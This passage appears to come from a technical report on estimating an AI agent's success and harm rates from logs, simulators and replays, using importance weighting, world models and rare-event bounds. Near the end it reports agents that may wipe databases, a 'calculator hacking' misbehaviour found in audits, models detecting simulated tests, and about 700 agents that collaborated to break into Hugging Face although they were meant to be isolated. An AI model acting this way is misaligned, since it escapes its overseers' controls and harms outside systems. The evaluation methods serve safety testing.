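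Small errors in the probabilities multiply over many steps. If the ratio at each step is 10% too high, the weight of a 20-step run is 6.7 times what it should be. Self-normalising the weights cancels an error that all runs share, but not one that affects some kinds of run more than others.

Medical records have the same problem. They show which treatment a doctor gave but not how likely the doctor was to give another. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) applies self-normalised, per-decision and doubly robust estimates to intensive-care records, because testing treatment policies on patients isn't feasible. These estimates can be no more accurate than the model of how doctors choose treatments.

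A second difficulty is that a language agent's actions are text. If an agent would have written each of the 40 tokens in an engineer's command with probability 0.5, it would have written the whole command about once in a trillion attempts. It might well have written another command that does the same thing, but the formula treats that as a different action. Gonuguntla points out that the logging policy likewise gives almost no probability to most of the target agent's actions, so coverage fails in practice even if no probability is exactly zero.

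Developers meet milder forms of this problem when they train a model on text from a slightly older version of itself, since the two versions are much closer to each other than an agent is to an engineer. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the ratio for each token stayed fairly stable along a long output, while the ratio for the accumulated text moved further and further from 1. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) found that most tokens with extreme ratios in failed training runs were formatting symbols such as angle brackets. These symbols have little to do with the quality of the work, but they recur often enough to increase the variance of the weights.

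The third difficulty is hidden information, and it can get worse with each decision. In the earlier example, clerks refunded suspicious requests only if the customer sounded honest on the phone. Judging by the log, 40% of suspicious claims were genuine, but the true share was 17.5%. Suppose a refund now needs approval from several clerks in turn, each of whom phones the customer and judges as accurately as the first. For an agent that approves everything, weighting would put the share of genuine claims at 40% with one clerk, 68% with two and 87% with three, though the true share is still 17.5%. Each clerk removes more of the false claims, and the weights then scale up the remaining cases as if they were a fair sample. If the tester estimates each clerk's approval probabilities from the cases that reached that clerk, the weights still average 1, so the usual check doesn't reveal the error.

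### A test with known answers

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting on language models under conditions easier in most respects. They took 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous models, and collected replies from five policies. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model made deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every reply, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, also scored the replies.

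The researchers then estimated each policy's average score in several ways and counted how often each method ranked a pair of policies correctly, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Logged replies, self-normalised weights | 38% |
| Logged replies, smoothed weights | 47% |
| Fresh replies, cheap grader as it stands | 91% |
| Fresh replies, cheap grader calibrated on some GPT-5 scores | 94% |

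With the self-normalised weights, the effective sample size was 0.4–0.7% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy, or about 20 to 35 replies. It was 26% even for the same model with a new seed, where every weight should have been 1. To get a probability, the researchers fed a recorded reply back into the model and read off how likely each token was. They suspect that the service hosting the models didn't reproduce these probabilities reliably. Keeping an old model therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer can recover the probabilities behind its log. Firms that rent models may not be able to use the method. Landesberg and Narayan note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't offer this kind of scoring for their chat models.

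Smoothing made the weights depend only on the cheap grader's score and change steadily with it. This raised the effective sample size to 82–99%, yet the rankings stayed close to chance. Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by poor coverage. Let T be a set of replies typical of the target policy, and suppose that a share α of the target's replies and a share β of the logged replies fall in it. They prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate from n replies is at least

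(σ · α / √(β · n)) · √(1 + χ²),

where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the score for any reply in T, and χ² measures how differently the two policies spread their replies within T. For example, if 90% of an agent's replies are of a kind that makes up 1% of the log, α/√β is 9. Ignoring χ², the log would need at least 81 times as many replies as it would if that factor were 1.

In the experiment, α was 90% by construction and β was 19–49% for the three differing policies, so the coverage factor was only about 1.3 to 2.1. The reported inflation of the standard error was 24- to 61-fold, so most of it must come from the mismatch within T. The model with different instructions had the best coverage of the three but the largest inflation.

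The bound also applies to the true weights, whereas smoothed weights can avoid it by accepting bias. A simpler explanation for the smoothed weights' failure is that they were nearly equal. At an effective sample size of 95%, a weighted average can differ from the plain average of the logged scores by at most about 0.22 standard deviations. The smoothed estimates would then mostly repeat the logging policy's score, whichever policy the tester asked about. This is also consistent with their typical error, which was as low as for fresh replies, at about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the unhelpful model left out. If the remaining policies are about equally good, an estimate that barely changes between them will be close to each one's score but can't rank them. A high effective sample size is reassuring only if the tester didn't get it by making the weights more equal.

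Importance weighting becomes less accurate as text gets longer, even when the probabilities are known exactly. In a simulation with exact weights, the share of logged text typical of the target policy fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400 when the policies differed by a medium or large amount. The typical error of weighting rose from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error from fresh outputs stayed at about 0.01. A doubly robust estimate that combined fresh replies with weighted logs got 94.1% of pairs right, no better than fresh replies alone.

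The success of fresh replies doesn't carry over to every kind of work, because a chat reply is easy to generate and changes nothing in the world, unlike a step in a negotiation or in handling an outage. The test also used another model's opinions as the ground truth. A model made the logged decisions, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of unrecorded reasons behind human decisions.

### Where weighting works

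Weighting is much more useful if tasks are short, the actions are few and the agent behaves much like the people it would replace. Suppose claims handlers approve 70% of one kind of case, refuse 20% and escalate 10% to a senior colleague, while an agent would approve 60%, refuse 20% and escalate 20%. The average squared weight is 0.6²/0.7 + 0.2²/0.2 + 0.2²/0.1 = 1.11. The effective sample size of 1,000 logged cases is then about 720 after three such decisions and about 580 after five. With only three possible actions, the firm can easily check coverage, and it can estimate the handlers' probabilities from a modest number of cases, provided the files contain what the handlers knew.

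The same calculation is more favorable for small changes to an existing agent. Judging by the 60% column of the earlier table, a slightly more cautious version may be easy to evaluate from the old version's log. Landesberg and Narayan suggest relying on logs only if at least 70% of the logged outputs are typical of the new policy. Only the same model with a new seed met that threshold. The threshold suits about 5,000 replies and differences of about 0.02, so a firm that has more data or only needs to detect larger differences could accept a lower percentage.

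### A lower bound instead of an estimate

A manager deciding whether to deploy an agent may need only good evidence that its success rate is above some minimum, not the exact rate. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives a lower bound for this purpose. The paper illustrates it with 100,000 runs of 20 steps each on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a program drives a weak car out of a valley. Scores lie between 0 and 1 before weighting, and the average weighted score was 0.191. The largest weighted score in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

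Standard confidence bounds fail here because they allow for the largest possible value. One classic inequality gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a number that can't be below zero. Thomas and colleagues clip the weighted scores first. Clipping lowers their expected value, so anything below the clipped average's true value is also below the agent's true performance. Write Y for a weighted score after clipping at c, Ȳ for the average of n of them and S² for their variance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

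J(π_t) ≥ Ȳ − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2S² · ln(2/δ) / n).

A low ceiling makes Ȳ too small, and a high one makes the second term too large. The researchers choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because using the same data for both would invalidate the guarantee. With c around 100, the 95% lower bound was 0.154, compared with 0.055 from the best of the older inequalities.

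The bound remains valid even if coverage fails, because actions missing from the log count as zero. The choice of score therefore matters for safety. If a tester gives 1 to each task that ends without harm, actions that nobody took lower the bound, which errs on the side of caution. If the tester gives 1 to each harmful task instead, an agent that does something destructive that no employee ever did will look harmless. The bound also assumes known probabilities, so it doesn't protect against hidden reasons, and in the mountain-car example it is far too loose to measure rare harm.

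In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh turn this approach into a rule for proposing new policies. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the method has at most a probability δ of proposing a policy that falls below the minimum. In simulation, Jiang and Li found that a similar rule accepted good policies more readily when it used doubly robust estimates, without accepting more bad ones.

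### Grouping commands into types

A firm can bring a language agent closer to these favorable conditions by weighting types of action instead of exact text. In a marketing test, Thomas and colleagues grouped advertisements into two classes, so each step had only two possible actions. For database tickets, the types could be inspecting, restarting, changing a setting, deleting data and asking a person. The firm can estimate the engineers' probabilities by counting types in similar tickets. To estimate the agent's probabilities, the firm can give the model the same prefix 100 times and count the types of action it proposes, without running any of the commands. A count of zero doesn't prove that the agent never takes a type of action. If an agent deletes data 3% of the time, about one in twenty sets of 100 proposals would include no deletion.

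The estimate stays unbiased if the actions within a type have the same consequences, or if the agent chooses among them in the same proportions as the engineers did. Otherwise the consistency condition fails. Suppose that 80% of the engineers' restarts affected one process and succeeded 90% of the time, while 20% affected the whole cluster and succeeded 40% of the time. The overall success rate for restarts in the log is then 80%. If the agent restarts the whole cluster in 80% of cases, its actual success rate is 50%, and more data won't correct the estimate while both actions share a label.

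Finer types reduce this bias but bring back the large weights. One check is to split the most important types in two and recalculate. If the estimate changes by much more than chance would explain, the original types were too coarse. If it barely changes, that is mild support for the original types, since a different split might still have changed the estimate.

Types that work well for estimating usefulness can be wrong for estimating safety. Reading a status page and reading a file of passwords are both inspections, and they may contribute equally to solving a ticket. But a tester who wants to estimate harm has to separate them, and the engineers' log often contains no examples of someone reading a password file.

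## Can a simulator supply outcomes that were never recorded?

If no engineer ever opened a file of passwords, the log can't show what would have happened next, no matter how a tester weights its records. A simulator can always return an outcome, but that outcome comes from the simulator instead of the real system.

In the payments-database ticket, the simulator must supply several kinds of outcome. When the agent requests node 2's memory graph, the simulator must provide the tool's output and the data behind it. When the agent restarts node 3, the simulator must reproduce the wider environment's reactions: a backup breaks off, an alert fires, and clients reconnect. When the agent asks the finance team whether it may stop the reporting job, the simulator must provide a person's answer.

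Logs help most with tools and data. The firm can restore its files and database tables as they stood when the ticket opened and run the agent's commands on that copy. A language model can imitate the tools the firm can't copy, using logged outputs as examples. The log has to contain the command the system executed, which may differ from the one the agent wrote. Liu and colleagues describe a run of ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, in which a model wrote "go to garbagecan 1". The logging software found no matching command and substituted "go to cabinet 1". A simulator trained on the model's wording would learn that going to the garbage can leads to a cabinet.

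Testers usually simulate people by giving a language model a customer's situation and goal and telling it to play the customer. Some developers instead train a model on real conversations. The wider environment is the hardest part to build from logs, because many of its reactions never appear in a command's output.

### Digital twins of company systems

Some vendors sell simulated companies as "digital twins", but a twin may copy only the software that companies use, not any particular firm. Sadon and colleagues tested office agents on Era by Eon, which imitates the programming interfaces of 74 business products. An agent can query the imitation Zendesk exactly as it would query the real one, but a program generates the employees, customers and tickets, and none of them come from a real firm's logs. This helps with grading because the program that made the data can also compute the right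 answer to each task.

The imitation is also incomplete. Its version of AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, covers 23 services and responds to 868 of the 2,403 operations Amazon publishes for them. The test blocked every change, so it can't show what the agents' actions would have done.

A firm that wants to simulate itself has to copy both its records and the rules that run when a record changes. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test environment on the business software ServiceNow, with more than 4,000 such rules and 55 automated workflows. In the paper's example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee, who then holds more than three items. One workflow then lowers the employee's clearance level, which triggers a second workflow that takes away any item requiring clearance above the new level. The agent sees only a message that its assignment succeeded.

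In a February 2026 paper, Gupta and colleagues found that leading language models consistently failed to predict such chains, though newer models may do better. A language model simulating an office system would be prone to the same mistake, returning the success message but leaving out the lost equipment. When agents received a list of every database field that had changed, they completed up to seven times as many tasks. Firms that keep audit logs of such changes have much better material for a simulator than firms that store only commands and outputs.

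### How small errors add up

Suppose each simulated response has a probability ε of being wrong, given that all earlier ones were right. The chance that a run of T steps contains at least one wrong response is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

If a simulator gives a wrong response at 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, a 50-step run has a 39.5% chance of containing at least one wrong response. This is an upper limit on the share of runs that leave the true course, because some wrong responses make no difference. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the simulated average can therefore differ from the true one by at most 39.5 percentage points. An error rate of 0.1% would lower that limit to 4.9 points.

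The actual bias in a success rate will usually be much smaller, since some errors help the agent and others hurt it. The relative error can be much larger for rare harm. Suppose an agent wipes a database once in 2,000 tickets, and 1% of the derailed runs end in a disaster that wouldn't have happened in reality. The simulated rate of harm would then be about 0.4%, more than eight times the true rate.

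A simulator's errors also concentrate on actions that nobody logged, because it has no examples of their consequences. Testers need the simulator most for these actions. Suppose it is wrong 0.5% of the time on actions that engineers commonly took and 15% of the time on unfamiliar ones, which make up 2% of the log. A test on held-out tickets would then give an error rate of about 0.8% per step, which would put an error in about a third of 50-step runs. But if the agent takes unfamiliar actions 20% of the time, the simulator's error rate rises to 3.4% per step, and 82% of 50-step runs contain an error.

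A simulator can be wrong even about actions that are common in the records. Engineers may restart a whole cluster only when an outage is already severe, so a simulator trained on their tickets could wrongly predict that restarts prolong outages. A simulator trained on the refund log would also be biased, as importance weighting was, by what clerks heard on the phone but didn't write down.

### OpenAI's simulated coding tools

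Williams and colleagues tested tool simulation on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of a run, while a separate copy of GPT-5.4 supplied the responses to its tool calls. The newer model therefore couldn't damage a live system. The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated command could get its recorded response;
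- the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator could execute commands that didn't need a network;
- a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated ending to the same conversation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the gains added up.

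A realistic simulation can still give the wrong rate of harm. For example, a plausible but invented memory graph may lead the agent to restart the wrong machine. The judge and the simulator also come from the same model, so they may miss the same errors. A newer model may be better at detecting the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra's signs of suspicion in OpenAI's later Codex test suggest.

An average over all runs also reveals little about rare ones. Suppose 99% of the simulated endings were indistinguishable from real ones and the judge always caught the other 1%. The judge would then pick the simulated ending in 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of pairs, the reported figure. In the later Codex test, the monitor flagged only about 0.06% of Astra's tasks at severity 3 or above. Flaws in 1% of runs could therefore affect every run that counts towards the harm rate.

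A second check is more convincing because it measured misbehavior directly. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehavior were similar to those in real use inside the company. But a model redoing its own work probably repeats many of its earlier commands, and the simulator has recorded responses for those. Williams and colleagues note that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path. An agent that replaces an engineer will often take such a path. Williams and colleagues also give forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no real rates to compare them with.

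Some of the aids could leak the outcome. The original run shows how the work ended, so a simulator might include hints of the cause in its responses. A live service returns today's pages, including any written after the fix. But removing the original run would make it harder for the simulator to reproduce failures such as a dropped connection. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior.

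### A simulator trained only on logs

Liu and colleagues tried to do without any copy of the environment by training an autoregressive diffusion world model on logged runs alone. A diffusion model turns random noise into a realistic example by removing the noise a little at a time, as many image generators do. "Autoregressive" means that the model works one step at a time, and each response depends on what came before.

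A simulated run begins with an opening situation from the log, which an encoder converts into 64 numbers. An adapter turns the numbers into a form the agent can read, and the agent writes its next action. The world model then uses the history and the action to turn noise into the 64 numbers for the next situation over 50 rounds. The agent and the world model alternate until the world model predicts that the task is over or the run reaches 30 steps. The tester averages the scores of many runs and doesn't need to know the logging policy's probabilities.

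The researchers tested the method on question answering, science experiments in a text game, household chores and web shopping, with 256 to 744 logged runs per setting. For each agent, they made five versions that acted at random 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. The sixth setting combined two agents, so it had ten versions. They ran all the versions in the real environments to get their true ranking, then compared it with the rankings from the world model and five older methods.

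| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion world model | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Fitted-Q evaluation (learns the value of each action) | 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.82 |
| Direct method (predicts value, ignoring the agent's choices) | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust estimate | −0.15 | −0.90 | 0.40 |
| Plain importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 | 0.21 |

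The world model's lead is less impressive than it looks, because these rankings are easy to guess. An agent that acts at random more often nearly always does worse. Liu and colleagues publish the true success rates for the five single-agent settings. In those settings, ranking the versions by their share of random actions, without any data, gives an average correlation of about 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the world model. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem in an older method, fitted-Q evaluation, and modified it because its usual form automatically gives lower scores to more random versions.

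A correlation across only five versions is also very noisy. The published figures average the estimates from five repetitions before ranking them, and single repetitions gave correlations from −0.50 to 1.00. Weighting was also a weak baseline, because the agents differed so much from the logging policies that the weights could span 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, which leaves almost no usable data.

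The estimates can't serve as success rates, so a firm couldn't use them to tell whether an agent succeeds in 60% of cases. In one of the household-chores settings, the true rate was 15.3% for the version with no random actions and 0% for the fully random one, but the estimates were 0.554 and 0.541. A likely reason is that the algorithm in the paper's appendix appears to score each run by its similarity to stored successes, although the main text describes a sum of predicted rewards.

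The method also steers the simulated responses towards situations in which the agent would be likely to take the actions that usually come next in the log. This may bias the responses, because a real database's output doesn't depend on the agent's next move. Liu and colleagues argue that the steered runs follow the agent's true distribution if the model of the log is perfect, but their proof drops a factor. Suppose the logging policy chooses one of two actions 90% of the time and the agent chooses it 50% of the time. Their formula then gives 90% instead of the correct 50%. In practice, the agent chooses its own actions during a simulated run, so the steering distorts only the responses. Removing the steering lowered the correlation on web shopping from 0.90 to 0.30, so it may help with ranking.

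The most useful result for other testers may be that Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between how well a version of the world model predicted held-out data and how accurately it evaluated agents. A firm therefore can't choose a good simulator just by checking its predictions on old logs.

### Simulated customers are easier to help

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves the customers of an airline and an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in the test's 165 tasks, then repeated the tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to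 77.8% of tasks.

The simulators were more helpful than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators often began by giving a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When the agent made mistakes, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest another approach.

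Making the simulators more human isn't simple. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or write more like people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the models followed the task instructions poorly. The researchers also rewrote one simulator's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

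The choice of simulator can change the result by itself. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A firm could easily mistake a nine-point difference for an improvement in its agent.

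Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that had failed in every simulated run, and 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Chance explains part of the gap between 0% and 30.8%, since a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. Averaged over all six levels, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with people and 50% with simulated users. The gap at a single level averaged 15 points, but the errors ran in opposite directions and partly cancelled in the overall average. They might not cancel with a different mix of tasks.

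The simulator was also more accurate for some groups than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for US speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Differences in success between the four countries were not statistically significant.

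The bias probably differs between agents, because they handle missing information differently, so simulated customers may not even rank agents correctly. Suppose agent A asks for missing details and succeeds in 70% of cases. Agent B guesses, and succeeds in 75% of cases if the customer has given every detail but only 40% otherwise. If half of real customers give every detail, B succeeds in 57.5% of cases, which is worse than A. With a simulator that gives every detail 95% of the time, B succeeds in 73% and looks better than A. The simulator would also hide the risk that B's guesses lead it to refund the wrong customer's order.

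The human results are also limited, because people in both studies played assigned roles and had no money or holiday of their own at stake. Real customers may be less patient than the participants or know their own orders better.

### Simulation or importance weighting?

Importance weighting uses real outcomes but may have far too few relevant ones. A simulator can produce as many runs as the firm can pay for, but its errors affect all of them. With 10,000 simulated runs, the standard error of a success rate near 50% is half a percentage point. If the simulator biases the success rate by five points, the estimate will still be about five points off, even with another 10,000 runs.

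Which method is better depends on the length of the task and how much the agent's choices differ from those in the log. In the earlier example with 20 steps and an agent that usually chose differently from the logging policy, a million logs were as informative as about 50 runs. The standard error would be about seven points, so the simulator with a five-point bias would do better. For the claims agent, which made three decisions much like the staff's, 1,000 logs were as informative as about 720 runs. The standard error would be about two points, so the same simulator would do worse.

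Failures are also easier to detect with weighting than with a simulator. If the log contains no suspicious refunds, the average weight falls below 1. A simulator will produce an outcome for a suspicious refund even if the log contains none, and nothing in its output marks that outcome as a guess. A firm can combine the methods by using a simulator's predictions in a doubly robust estimate, but the weights can correct those predictions only where the log covers the agent's actions.

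### Testing the simulator against reality

The first check is to simulate the logging policy, whose real results the firm already has. If an older model produced the log, the tester can run that model in the simulator. If engineers produced it, the tester can feed in the commands from their tickets, using tickets that weren't used to build the simulator. The simulated outcomes should match the recorded ones in how often incidents end within the hour, how often commands fail and how often something breaks. With 1,000 held-out tickets and a success rate of 80%, chance would typically move the recorded rate by 1.3 points, so a bias of five points would stand out.

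During this check, the simulator has to continue from its own earlier responses. If the tester resets it to the recorded situation after every step, its errors can't accumulate as they would in a real test of the agent.

Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a simulator that had memorised typical tickets could reproduce the engineers' results and still be wrong about every action they never took. To test the simulator on those actions, the firm needs real forks in which the agent does something the engineer didn't. It keeps these forks out of the simulator's training data and aids, then gives the simulator the same situation and action and compares its result with the real one. The sample should include plenty of rare and destructive actions, which are safe to try on a copy.

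Even a perfect score on the forks leaves a lot of uncertainty about long tasks. If the simulator responds correctly in all 200 forks, its error rate on such actions could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, 53% of runs with 50 such actions would contain an error. Some forks should therefore continue for many steps, so that the firm can compare final outcomes as well as single responses.

People can't be restored to an earlier state, so the equivalent check is to repeat some of the tasks with real people. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for a broad comparison of agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking changes. If the firm picks those tasks at random, it can also correct the simulated success rate by subtracting the average gap between simulated and real results, as it would for a cheap grader. It has to measure the gap again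 for each new agent, because the success rate of an agent that asks good questions falls less when real customers replace simulated ones.

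## Can replay show that serious harm is rare?

A simulator that responds correctly in 200 trials may still be wrong 1.5% of the time. The same arithmetic limits what harmless replays can show about an agent. If an agent does serious harm in a share p of tasks, the chance that n independent replays all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

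If more than 3/n of runs were harmful, the chance of seeing at least one harmful run in n runs would be above 95%, so when none is seen, 3/n is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

Suppose an agent completed 1.3 million independent replays, the number of conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues, without serious harm. The upper limit on its rate of serious harm would then be 2.3 per million tasks. A tester would need 30 million replays without serious harm to rule out a rate of one in ten million. One million would hardly help, because an agent with that rate would get through them without serious harm nine times in ten.

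Most firms have far fewer tasks to replay. A firm with 100 tickets a month has 1,200 after a year, and a clean replay of all of them only limits the rate of serious harm to 0.25%, so next year's 1,200 tickets could still bring three serious harms. However large n is, a clean replay of n tasks leaves room for about three serious harms in the next n. An agent that wipes a production database once in 2,000 tickets would pass the firm's test 55% of the time.

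### Repeated and similar tasks

The firm could replay each of its 1,200 tickets 25 times, for 30,000 runs. If harm occurs at random with the same probability in every run, the limit falls to one in 10,000. But harm may depend on the ticket. For example, a few tickets might contain an ambiguous instruction that always leads the agent to delete the wrong records. Repeating tickets without that instruction would never reveal the problem, so the limit would stay at 0.25%. Likewise, if 500 of the 1,200 tickets come from one outage, they may provide little more evidence than a single ticket.

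Real models fall between these extremes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B replied once to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it replied 10,000 times to each request with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Repeats can therefore expose many harmful answers that a single reply misses, but the wording of a request also mattered a lot. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million, so thousands of repeats would probably have found none. That chance rose to 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

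### Harm that the grader misses

The limit also assumes that the grader detects every harm. If it detects a share d of harms, a replay with no detected harm limits the rate to 3/(d · n). A grader that detects one harm in five makes the limit five times as high. If d could be zero, the replay sets no limit.

A tester can estimate d by planting known harms among the runs. But even if the grader catches all 30 planted harms, by the same rule it could still miss up to 10% of such cases, and real harms may be harder to spot than planted ones. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, checked a monitor that detects cheating against examples people found by hand, and it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

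Williams and colleagues had to make an assumption about d when they looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations. They assumed that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Even with ten such kinds, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%, which gives the 95% confidence they wanted. The audit found no new kind, which under this assumption rules out any above that rate. The evidence that the audit is this sensitive is thin, because it comes from only one earlier misbehavior, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught but which was fairly common.

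### Replaying dangerous tasks more often

A tester who knows which tasks are risky can replay them more often than they occur, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose that in 1% of a firm's million archived tickets, the agent would have permission to delete live data. It destroys data in one of every 200 runs on those tickets and does no harm on the rest, but the tester doesn't know these rates. The overall rate is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. In 10,000 replays chosen at random, the tester would have a 61% chance of seeing no harm.

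Suppose the tester uses half of the 10,000 replays for tickets with deletion rights. The tester then weights the results in the same way as for a changed mix of tasks.

| Tickets | Share of real tickets | Replays | Harmful runs | Weight | Weighted harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deletion rights | 1% | 5,000 | 25 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Without | 99% | 5,000 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 |
| All | 100% | 10,000 | 25 | | 0.5 |

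Dividing 0.5 by 10,000 gives the correct rate of 0.005%. A count of 25 typically varies by about five, so the estimate is accurate to within about a fifth. It would take 500,000 random replays to produce 25 harmful ones.

But in the second row, the rate in tickets without deletion rights could still be as high as 0.06% after 5,000 clean runs. That is 12 times the overall estimate and twice the limit that 10,000 clean random replays would have given. Oversampling measures a danger precisely if someone can locate it, but it weakens the check for dangers elsewhere.

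Engineers developed such methods long before language models, because serious crashes are too rare to measure by ordinary driving. Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around a self-driving car more often than real drivers do. The simulated cars learned only from safety-critical moments, and weights based on natural driving data corrected the crash rate for the added danger. This made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. The method relied on detailed records of how often human drivers cut in or brake hard. Few offices have comparable records of their own work, such as how often a colleague sends an ambiguous instruction to delete something.

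### Estimating rare answers from a language model

Angell and colleagues apply the idea to a model's answers instead of its tasks. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the change with importance weights. Because the tester designs the policy that produces the data, the tester can keep the weights from becoming extreme, for instance by having the unsafe version write only the first few words before the original model takes over.

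With this method, 1,000 answers per request generally gave the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues say 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But at that rate, the 10,000 ordinary answers used as a check contain only about one harmful answer. The comparison also leaves out requests whose ordinary answers included no harmful ones, so it can't confirm the estimates for the rarest harms.

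Applying this to an office agent would be difficult. The tester needs the model's weights, which a firm that rents a commercial model doesn't have. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to long conversations, but the statistical weights then multiply at every turn, and the tester also needs a simulated user.

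Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger number of requests. For each request, they measure how likely the model is to give a particular harmful response. Let Q(n) be the level that only one request in n exceeds. They found that for large n, roughly,

−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose that the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the riskiest in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻⁴.

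Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. About a third of their forecasts of the worst request were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a fixed harmful text or keyword, which is easy to compute but only approximates real harm.

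The forecast also assumes that the test requests and the future ones come from the same source. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling for later versions of their method but warn that it would fail if a model's new abilities created dangers that old conversations don't bring out.

### Harms that no employee caused

Logs of human work contain few examples of the harms that matter most, partly because people work slowly. An engineer who runs a faulty deletion command on one server may see the error and stop, so the log records a small mistake. An agent could run the same command on 400 servers within a minute.

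The agent's permissions may also differ from those of the staff. An engineer may need a colleague's approval to access the payments system, while the agent works through a service account that can access every system. A tester who finds all the tickets in which engineers used deletion rights could still miss those in which only the agent would have them. Selecting tickets by the agent's permissions would be better than selecting them by what the staff did.

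Agents also do things that an employee would be unlikely to try. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an attack that lasted several days in July 2026. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

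A firm that replays its tickets one at a time can't observe a harm that needs many agents. Even 30 million clean single-agent replays would put no upper bound on that harm's probability, because the formula applies only to the kind of run the tester repeated.

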